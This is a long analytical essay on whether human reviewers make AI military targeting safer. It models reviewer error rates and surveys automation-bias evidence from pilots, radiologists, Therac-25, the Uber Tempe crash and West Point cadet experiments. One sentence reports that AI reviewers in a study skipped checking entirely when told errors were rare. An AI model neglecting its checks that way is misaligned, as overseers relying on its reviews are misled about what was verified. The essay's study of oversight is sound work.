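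According to the +972 article excerpted by Longreads (2024), officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the person was male. This check catches nearly every woman the program marked by mistake, but almost no wrongly marked men. The article's claims come from unnamed intelligence sources, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) contrasts them with a different account of the review.

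### Why a better machine can make the reviewer worse

When errors become rare, people tend to catch a smaller share of them, partly because they become less willing to reject things. A reviewer judges how odd each nomination looks and rejects those above some threshold. Some correct nominations look odd and some wrong ones look ordinary, so a reviewer who raises the threshold rejects fewer correct nominations but misses more errors. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from visual search experiments. It found that when the items people were searching for were rare, their threshold for reporting one rose by a large amount, with no reliable change in their ability to tell those items from distractors.

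A reviewer who raises the threshold for rejecting nominations can let more wrong attacks through even though the machine has improved. Suppose engineers halve the machine's error rate from 10 to 5 per cent, and an attentive reviewer (d = 0.8, r = 0.1) responds by raising the threshold until r is 0.02. If the oddness of correct and of wrong nominations follows two bell curves of equal width, d falls to about 0.53. Of 1,000 nominations, 50 are now wrong and the reviewer approves about 24 of them, compared with 20 from the worse machine. For this reviewer, halving the error rate increases the number of wrong attacks if d falls below 0.6.

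With the old threshold, the reviewer in this example would have approved 10 wrong nominations and refused 95 correct ones, a total of 105 mistakes. The new threshold reduces the total to about 43, so a careful reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should adopt it, but it also leads to more attacks on the wrong targets. It is uncertain whether officers would shift as much as people in experiments. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and officers seldom find out that quickly.

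The errors that remain after a machine improves may also be harder for people to spot. A new model might stop mistaking tractors for tanks but still mistake inflatable decoys for them, and decoys fool people too. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that untrained reviewers missed 8.5 per cent of false matches in the least strict range of machine settings and 21 per cent in the strictest. But the machine makes about a hundred times fewer false matches in the strictest range, so far fewer get past the machine and reviewer combined. A drop in d offsets part of the gain from a better machine, but only sometimes all of it.

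Reviewers may also decide that checking isn't worth the effort. When the AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* learned that only 2 per cent of drafts contained an error, three in four checked nothing.

### A lower error rate and more wrong attacks

A slow process that approves 100 targets, 5 per cent of them wrong, leads to 5 wrongful attacks. The faster process with the attentive reviewer approves 830 targets, 2.4 per cent of them wrong, and leads to 20 wrongful attacks. Its error rate is about half as high, but it causes four times as many wrongful attacks.

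Which process is safer depends on whether the slow one would eventually have attacked the other 730 targets. If so, at the same error rate, it would have made about 42 wrongful attacks in all, and the faster process is clearly better. If not, the faster process has added 15 wrongful attacks. Defenders of AI targeting will tend to assume the first case and critics the second, and both can cite correct figures.

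Some evidence suggests that speed leads to more attacks, at least over short periods. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. This one-day figure doesn't show whether the whole campaign hit more targets than a slower one would have. But if the number of attacks rises tenfold, the error rate must fall to a tenth of its old level to keep the number of wrongful attacks the same.

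For some systems the required improvement is very large. A former Israeli chief of staff said that one system could generate around 100 targets a day, compared with about 50 a year previously, Tech Brew reports. If, for illustration, 5 of the old 50 were wrong, an army that attacked everything on the new list would need an error rate of about 1 in 7,300 to keep to five wrongful attacks a year. A reviewer with the rates used here could not get close to that unless the machine were already extremely accurate.

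### When refusals cost more than they save

The attentive reviewer stops 80 wrong attacks but refuses 90 real targets in the process. Some of those may be launchers that fire on a town or a friendly unit that evening. If H is the harm done by a wrong attack and L the loss from sparing a real target, review does more good than harm only when

e × d × H > (1 − e) × r × L

With the attentive rates and e = 0.10, a wrong attack has to be about 1.1 times as bad as a wrongful refusal for the review to do more good than harm. If the machine improves to e = 0.01 and the reviewer stays the same, the reviewer stops 8 wrong attacks and refuses 99 real targets. A wrong attack then has to be more than 12 times as bad.

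This reviewer looks even worse if every wrong decision counts equally. A machine with e = 0.01 makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 on its own. With the attentive reviewer, the total rises to 101, because a reviewer who is right about 90 per cent of the time is overruling a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time. A high detection rate can hide these added mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on AI overseers, illustrates its measures with an overseer that rejects 99 per cent of errors and 58 per cent of correct recommendations. For the 1,000 nominations with e = 0.10, such an overseer would approve 1 wrong attack and reject 522 real targets.

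This objection is strongest in missile defence, where a wrongful refusal may sink the ship before anyone can reconsider. It is weaker for a parked launcher, because a unit that refuses the strike can usually look again and attack an hour later, but it can't undo a mistaken strike on a house. The objection also assumes that the machine is more accurate than the human reviewer. According to Tech Brew, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in American military tests as of 2024, compared with about 84 per cent for human analysts. Even a less accurate reviewer can help if he has information the machine lacks and overrules it only when that information is clear.

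### What the model leaves out

The formula counts every wrong attack equally. Twenty wrong approvals could mean strikes on twenty empty sheds, or on nineteen empty sheds and a school. An armed force could therefore make fewer errors and still kill more civilians if the remaining errors were in crowded places. Weighting each error by the number of people likely to be at the site would help, but if a database mislabels a school as a barracks, its estimate of that number will probably be wrong too.

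The same person's d can also vary. As Kahn and colleagues note, time limits, workload and stress can make automation bias worse or better. Fatigue can lower d, and an officer who has just come under rocket fire may approve launchers more readily than on a quiet morning. A simple average over the shift can therefore mislead. Suppose d is 0.8 in quiet hours, when 200 of the 1,000 nominations arrive, and 0.1 in busy hours, when the other 800 arrive. The average of the two rates is 0.45, but the reviewer catches only 24 of the 100 errors because most of them arrive in the busy hours.

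The largest gap is that armed forces often never learn whether a target was what they thought it was. In 2019 an American helicopter attack in the Syrian village of Barisha killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven had detected their vehicle. The U.S. military rejected the survivor's claim and never released the results of a second review. Such an attack may not count as an error in the military's own statistics. At the September hearing in Washington, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment asked how far the Pentagon verifies the accuracy of its thousands of strikes, Military Times reported.

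If investigators confirmed only 5 of the attentive reviewer's 20 wrong approvals, the official error rate would be 0.6 per cent instead of 2.4. Wrongful refusals are even harder to count, because a unit rarely goes back to find out what it declined to hit. An exercise can measure d by including seeded errors, which are nominations the assessor knows to be wrong. It can also measure r if the assessor knows which of the other nominations are right.

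## What civilian experiments and accidents show about people checking machines

Since the 1990s, psychologists have run civilian experiments in which they plant errors in automated aids and measure how often people catch them. The results can replace some of the illustrative detection rates with measured ones, although the experiments tested students, pilots and doctors rather than targeting officers. Accidents show in more detail how checking fails in real work, but they are a poor guide to how often it fails.

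### Students with an aid that sometimes failed

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999), reports the best-known early experiment. Eighty undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

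The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. On six it gave no instruction when the instrument readings required a response, and on six it gave an instruction that was inconsistent with the readings. The average scores in the first and last rows below come from *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research. The middle row shows the calculated score the aid would have received if it had pressed the buttons itself.

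| | Events handled correctly, of 100 | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | Unannounced events missed, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 83.7 | none given | 0.2 |
| Aid alone | 88 | 6 | 6 |
| Students with the aid | 88.7 | 3.9 | 2.4 |

Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the six unannounced events, and students with it missed 41 per cent. The events were the same for both groups, so the aid made people less watchful. Students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Their detection rate was therefore about 0.35.

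Overall, though, students scored better with the aid than without it, because it helped them on the 88 events where it worked. But they did only slightly better than the aid acting alone. They stopped two of its six wrong actions and caught three or four of the events it missed, but lost most of that gain by mishandling about five events that the aid got right. Someone who mainly feared wrong actions would still want the students there, but they would make little difference to someone who counted all mistakes equally.

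The students guessed that the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94, so they did not lean on it because they thought highly of it. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make the most errors. Asking officers whether they trust their software may therefore reveal little about whether they check it.

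In another experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. The second member of each pair helped monitor the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors as the single students, which fits the earlier calculation that a second reviewer adds little when the two are not independent. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either. Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after the usual training, but the teaching had no effect on how many events they missed.

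These frequencies were measured in undergraduates who took part for course credit and had two five-minute practice runs. An airline or an air force could reasonably say that its own people are different.

### Professional pilots

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested that objection in 1998 with professional pilots who flew airliners with computerised displays. In the simulator, the pilots missed about 55 per cent of the unannounced automation failures.

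Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that an engine fire has five indicators besides the message on the alerting display. A false fire message then appeared on that display, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

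The pilots knew the right procedure and didn't follow it. Some also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared. Investigators who ask an officer what they checked before a mistaken strike could therefore get an honest account of a check that never took place.

Mosier and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots flying the same scenarios without automation. Their results therefore show that expertise does not make people immune, but not how much it protects them. Aviation Today mentions a separate study that made this kind of comparison, in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists.

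Mosier and colleagues also made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable. Either way, telling officers they will be held accountable for a strike is a weak substitute for making sure they can examine it.

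In their 2010 review of the wider research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that both experts and novices become complacent about automation and that simple practice does not cure it. They were also pessimistic about training and instructions, more so than Skitka's result on wrong instructions would suggest. Practice probably fails partly because the machine usually works during it, so a person who skips the check gets the right answer sooner.

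Their review also found that complacency appears mainly when several tasks compete for people's attention. In 1993 Parasuraman and two colleagues found that people who were also flying and managing fuel missed many failures of an automated engine monitor, while people who only watched the monitor caught nearly all of them. An officer who reviews one nomination in a quiet room is much better placed to catch an error than one who is also on the radio, writing a report and tracking two aircraft. Dickerson's objection to jobs that consist only of approval concerns boredom over long periods, which a short single-task experiment does not test.

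### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

Radiologists are closer to image analysts than pilots are, because their job is to study images, increasingly with a machine's assessment beside them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

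*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of images correctly when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

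The AI may not have caused all of that fall. Every radiologist saw a suggestion with every image, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly unaided. A wrong rating also isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since two neighbouring categories can be hard to tell apart. An aid that errs on 12 images out of 40 is too inaccurate for a hospital to buy. With a more accurate one, radiologists might miss an even larger share of the errors, as the visual search experiments suggest.

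In a smaller experiment, experience appeared to help more. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI's finding was a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable 23 per cent of the time, down from 63 per cent when they read the same scans without the AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63 per cent both times. That is encouraging, but each experience group had only three readers, and the AI's errors were false alarms that an expert could look at and dismiss.

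Experts may have more trouble when the machine fails to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the AI failed to mark some cancers. Readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 39 per cent with these false negatives, compared with 71 per cent. Eye-tracking showed that this was because the radiologists looked less often and for less time at the cases in which the AI had missed something. The military equivalent is the unmarked hospital beside a target. The study suggests that a missing alert affects where people look as well as what they conclude.

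Even people who recognise a machine's error do not always reject it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4 per cent of the cases that residents had categorised correctly themselves, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the wrong estimate. This happened without the pressure of a queue, an enemy or a commanding officer.

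### Losing the skill to check

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied whether routine use of AI affects doctors' own ability to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists did without AI, some before their Polish centres adopted it and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

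If the doctors' skill fell by that much within months, the finding is serious for any unit that expects its analysts to take over when the software fails. But Budzyń and colleagues compared two periods rather than assigning anyone to work with or without AI, and other things changed between those periods. The centres were doing many more colonoscopies by the second period, so tiredness or haste could explain part of the drop. Once doctors could choose whether to use AI, they may also have sent different patients for examination without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes the same general criticism of the before-and-after design. These problems make the study a weak basis for predicting the size of any skill loss, though it is still a good reason to measure it.

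Training with AI might even leave people more skilled. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that endoscopists who had learned with an AI detector later scored better on quality measures in their independent work than those trained conventionally. The study was retrospective and covered only six endoscopists, so individual talent could easily account for the difference. Still, trainees may learn to recognize subtle adenomas by seeing many that the detector has marked, while experienced doctors who rely on it to find them may get out of practice.

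In *Diminishing Skills?*, Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They performed below the standard for an airline transport licence, although they believed they had kept a high degree of skill. Gillen had no record of the pilots' earlier performance, so he could not show that automation caused the shortfall. Their overconfidence is harder to dismiss, and it is a good reason not to rely on officers' own view of whether they could manage without the software.

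Some skills also fade faster than others. Inside Science's *How Cockpit Computers Prejudice Pilots' Performance* (2014) describes tests on 16 airline pilots in a 747-400 simulator. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their thinking skills faded without practice, making it harder to keep track of the flight and work out what had gone wrong. Reviewing target nominations depends almost entirely on thinking skills like these.

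### Where people and AI did well together

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from breast screening in Sweden. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist then read the lower-risk images, and two read the riskiest.

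Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group had almost the same rate of false alarms and needed 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm, so the researchers followed the women for two years to see which cancers screening had missed. In the final results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, screening missed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse.

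This is better evidence than any of the laboratory studies that people working with AI can match or beat people working alone in real use at large scale. The radiologists also did more than approve the software's conclusions. A trained reader still examined every woman's original mammogram, and the software directed extra attention to the risky ones. The five reviewers in the earlier example, by contrast, left most nominations unread.

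MASAI does not show what the radiologists added to the software, because no group of women had their mammograms read by AI alone. The trial therefore cannot compare the same machine with and without a person, which is the comparison that matters most for an approval step.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The shortfall was modest (a standardised difference of −0.23, where 0.2 is conventionally small) and was concentrated in tasks where people had to make a decision rather than create something, such as a text or an image.

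The most important factor was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. Combining them usually improved on both when the people were better, but usually gave worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment, people classifying images of birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In another, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. The bird experts were apparently better than the readers of hotel reviews at knowing when to overrule the machine.

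Ethan Goh and colleagues found something similar among doctors in a 2024 randomised trial. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, some with the usual reference tools and some with GPT-4 as well. Those with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it 74, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it often failed to use the better answer available to them. They had little training in how to query the model, and language models are better suited to tidy written cases than to real patients, so the gap in a clinic would probably be smaller.

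Automation bias is only half of the civilian evidence. The results behind Vaccaro and colleagues' average also vary widely, and the experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has improved considerably since then. If it has overtaken people in a given task, the results suggest that human review will now tend to reduce overall accuracy more than before. But the earlier calculations showed that a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can still reduce wrong attacks, and few of these experiments weighted one kind of mistake more heavily than another.

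### Therac-25 and the habit of pressing "proceed"

The details of Dickerson's main example, the Therac-25, support some parts of his argument better than others. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

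The Therac-25 could treat a patient with a weak beam of electrons, or aim a far stronger beam at a metal target to produce X-rays. Firing the strong beam with the target out of the way was dangerous, and an earlier model had hardware that physically prevented it. The manufacturer left that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

In March 1986, at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the correction, but because she had made it within about eight seconds, part of the software kept the old setting. The machine fired the strong beam straight at the patient, stopped, and displayed "Malfunction 54", a code the operator's manual did not explain. The beam had overwhelmed the sensors that measured the dose, so the reading on her console indicated that the patient had received too little.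 She pressed P, for "proceed", and the machine fired again. The video link to the treatment room was unplugged that day and the intercom was broken, so she could not see or hear him trying to get up.

Given what the operator knew, pressing P to proceed was sensible. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, about 40 times on some days at one clinic, and Military Times reports dozens or hundreds of restarts a day. Proceeding had been the right choice each of those times, so operators had learned that the machine's warnings meant little.

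Doctors respond to drug warnings in much the same way. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in 2006 and found that clinicians override between 49 and 96 per cent of the safety alerts from prescribing software. Many of these overrides are correct, since the software often warns about interactions that the doctor already knows of or that hardly matter. But a doctor who dismisses many useless alerts in a morning is likely to dismiss the next one just as quickly. The commanders who reportedly set aside alerts about old records before the Minab strike may also have been used to seeing useless ones, though nobody has published how often those alerts were wrong.

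The Tyler accident shows in more detail than any experiment how an approval step can fail. It is weaker evidence about attention, because a perfectly alert operator would have had the same useless code, false dose reading and blank video screen. The operator lacked a reading that did not come from the machine. With such a reading, people did find the fault. After a second overdose at the same clinic a few weeks later, the clinic's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to retrace what she had typed until they could reproduce the malfunction, and then he measured the dose.

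We also can't tell from the Therac-25 accidents how often operators fail. The Tyler clinic had treated more than 500 patients with the machine before the first accident there, and nobody recorded how often operators at any clinic stopped because something looked odd.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was on the loop, meaning she was supposed to monitor the car and take over if necessary.

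The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous path with each change, so it never determined that she was crossing. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited one second, a delay Uber's engineers had built in to avoid violent braking at false alarms. The alert to the driver sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Vasquez had been glancing down at a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

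Vasquez would probably have avoided the collision if she had been watching the road, and the NTSB gave her distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, which it considered a predictable result of the job. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The alert left a fifth of a second, which is too little time to react, so in practice Vasquez had to watch an empty road for hours and spot the hazard before the software alerted her.

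The Uber crash is a closer analogue than Therac-25 for a weapon with a person on the loop, because the car, like the weapon, carries on unless the person intervenes. It shows that a trained, paid supervisor can stop watching, and explains fairly well why. We can't estimate how often this happens from one driver on one night without knowing how many others sat through the same shifts and braked in time. In 2023 Vasquez, the driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. Elish's "moral crumple zone" is a fair description of that outcome, although a driver who watches television at the wheel is partly to blame.

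### Errors that people caught, and good advice they refused

We can't estimate how often people catch machine errors from accidents alone, because accidents are the cases in which nobody caught the error in time. Investigators seldom write reports about cases in which, for example, a technician noticed a problem on a screen and cancelled the treatment.

A few successful interventions do leave a record, usually because something else went wrong. In October 2008 a faulty sensor unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 fed false data to the flight computers, which twice pushed the nose down over the Indian Ocean. The drops injured more than a hundred people, and without those injuries few people outside Qantas would have heard of the incident. The pilots regained control, distrusted the stream of contradictory warnings and landed at a remote airfield in Western Australia with everyone alive. They could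 see the horizon, had years of flying experience, and had controls that still mostly worked.

People also cause accidents by rejecting a machine that is right. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course above Überlingen, in southern Germany. The automatic collision-avoidance system told the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. An overworked air traffic controller, who could not see these instructions, told the airliner to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller while the cargo jet's crew followed the system, so both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people. Like Tempe, this accident shows only that such a failure can happen and how. But it is also a reason not to treat Therac-25 as proof that people trust machines too much.

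Dickerson's other example, the outages at Amazon, is weaker evidence. Military Times reported that Amazon called an internal meeting after a string of failures on its shopping site, "apparently caused by AI assisted coding tools". In February 2026, Amazon disputed a similar report about its cloud business and attributed that interruption to misconfigured access controls, which it called user error. Even if AI tools were at fault in every case, the reports don't show whether an engineer reviewed the faulty changes, how long the review took or what the engineer could see, so they don't yet establish anything about human approval. The outages are still a reason to look at how companies review machine-written code.

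### Human oversight as a reason to accept a worse machine

Ben Green examined 41 policies from governments and other bodies around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argued that nearly all of them are based on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but that research shows people tend to miss the algorithms' errors and override good advice.

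He also argued that the policies do harm by giving agencies cover for flawed algorithms, and he proposed reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm in a serious decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it effectively. Without that evidence, the agency could not count human oversight as a safeguard.

Good evidence supports the first half of Green's argument, though performance varies a lot between tasks and MASAI's radiologists did very well. The second half is close to Dickerson's claim that an ineffective human is worse than none, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. Green shows that officials use human oversight to defend algorithms. To show that oversight also leads them to accept worse algorithms, he would need to know what they would have bought if nobody could have promised a human check.

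The Tempe crash comes closer to showing that than anything in the policies. Uber's Volvos came with automatic emergency braking. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, so the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other, and relied on the person in the driver's seat to brake in an emergency. Uber might have disabled the Volvo system for technical reasons anyway. But without someone in that seat, it could hardly have put a car on a public road with no working way to brake hard for a pedestrian.

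## Judging whether civilian findings apply to trained operators in combat

The claim that a human in the loop automatically makes a system safe is about every such system, so one counterexample disproves it. The Therac-25 accident in Tyler, Texas, is a counterexample because the machine delivered the second overdose only after the operator told it to proceed. This is true whether or not hospitals resemble battlefields. But the accident doesn't show how often officers in a targeting cell would approve a machine's mistake, which could be one time in a hundred or nine times in ten.

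If the claim that a human in the loop makes military AI safe is limited to trained military crews, the Tyler accident no longer refutes it. Limiting the claim this way is reasonable, and is roughly Kahn's position. But safety is then attributed to the crews' training rather than their presence, so anyone defending the claim has to show that the training works.

### Possibility, mechanism and size

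The weakest conclusion people draw from civilian evidence is that a kind of failure is possible in a military unit. One well-documented civilian case supports this, unless something about the military system rules the failure out. For example, a launcher that physically cannot turn towards a friendly town will not fire on it, even if an operator presses the button carelessly.

Concluding that the same mechanism is at work requires more evidence, because the cause of the civilian failure has to be present in the unit, with nothing there to cancel it out. Therac-25 operators got into the habit of proceeding because the machine stopped so often for trivial reasons. Officers whose software raises forty pointless alerts a day will probably learn the same habit, but officers who see two alerts a week, both usually justified, probably won't. An assessor can count the alerts to see which case is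 closer. The conclusion is also stronger if the mechanism has appeared in people who have little else in common. Students, airline pilots and experienced radiologists have all followed wrong advice from machines, so the tendency doesn't seem to depend on being a student.

The most ambitious conclusion is that the effect will be the same size in combat as in the civilian study. That requires the people, the task, the time limit and the machine's error rate to be alike, or knowledge of how much each difference matters. Findings can fail this test even within one profession. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the percentages from Dratsch's mammogram experiment directly to hospitals, partly because the radiologists were responding to simulated advice rather than a product in use. If the percentages can't be applied to a radiology department, they can't be applied to an artillery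 headquarters either.

Favorable civilian findings need as much support as unfavorable ones. An officer who dismisses the flight-simulator results because students aren't soldiers can't then cite the Swedish breast-screening trial as proof that people and AI will work well together in war. If none of the civilian numbers apply, nobody knows how often reviewers in a targeting cell miss errors, and that uncertainty is not a good reason to rely on them.

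### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Some researchers have narrowed the gap by giving people a military task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at an aircraft with some of its features partly or entirely hidden.

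In each round, participants gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still undergoing it. Chance determined whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. For AI advice, Horowitz and Kahn estimated a rate of 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more inclined to follow AI advice than no course would. But Horowitz and Kahn compared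 people who already differed in background and did not train anyone, so this is only a possible risk for military trainers to consider.

Changing an answer isn't the same as making a mistake. Someone who first says "enemy", hears correctly that the aircraft is friendly and switches has used the adviser well. Many participants also had good reason to take advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have given them 2.5. A person who can barely do a task should usually listen to an adviser who has had extensive training in it. (In this experiment the adviser was guessing too, but nobody told the participants that.)

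People also deferred to human advisers. Participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI when the researchers described the adviser as fully trained, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in training. Some of what looks like automation bias here may be ordinary deference to anyone who sounds qualified.

Horowitz and Kahn defended using the general public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to assume such personnel would do it differently from anyone else. Later, with a colleague at West Point, they tested future officers on the same task and found that these future officers did do it differently from the public.

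### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the U.S. Military Academy at West Point, who become Army officers when they graduate (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They invited all 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the experiment for a very small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

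The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide showing the wings and tail.

| | Cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
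| Adjusted estimate of switching when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, beliefs about AI and background in AI. The estimate for cadets is not very precise because it depends on about twenty mistakes, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent. But the public's interval starts at 15.0 per cent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

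The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had finished its training and in 4.6 per cent when told that it had not, while the public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. One would want an officer to treat an honest test report this way, but in the experiment the label was uninformative because advisers of both kinds were right equally often. A unit of people like these cadets would adjust its trust to whatever it was told about the software, and would trust the software too much or too little if that information was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also warn that procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm too much could lead to bad results even if the operator was not biased.

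### What the West Point percentages measure

The 3.9 and 9.0 per cent figures understate the chance that someone follows wrong advice, because they also count rounds in which the advice was right. Each participant had five easier rounds, and AI advice came up in about four rounds out of nine. That makes about 524 easier rounds with advice for the 236 cadets and 1,560 for the 702 members of the public. The reported totals, 516 and 1,592, are so close to these that they must include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. Since about half the advice was wrong, the chance of following wrong advice was about twice as high as the reported figures, or 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public. This agrees well with the adjusted estimates, which use only the rounds with wrong advice.

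The figures for rejecting correct advice have a more serious problem. If the advice was correct in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, then 229 rejections would mean that cadets refused correct advice nearly nine times in ten. The public's rate would be about the same. People with a guide in front of them are unlikely to be that stubborn. More likely, the researchers counted anyone who did not switch as rejecting the advice. A cadet who correctly called an aircraft friendly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then count as averse to algorithms.

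So the near-identical rejection rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent are weak evidence that the two groups were equally averse. They are also weak evidence for the study's conclusion that aversion was more common than automation bias. The cadets may have been less averse than the public. If both groups' first answers were right as often as their practice answers, correct advice contradicted the cadets about 59 times and they accepted it about 29 times, or roughly half. The public would have accepted it roughly one time in five. This is only a possibility, because practice scores are a rough guide to performance in the timed rounds. Kahn and colleagues had predicted lower aversion among cadets. They saw some support for this in the cadets' AI background and switching patterns, but counted the similar rejection rates as evidence against it.

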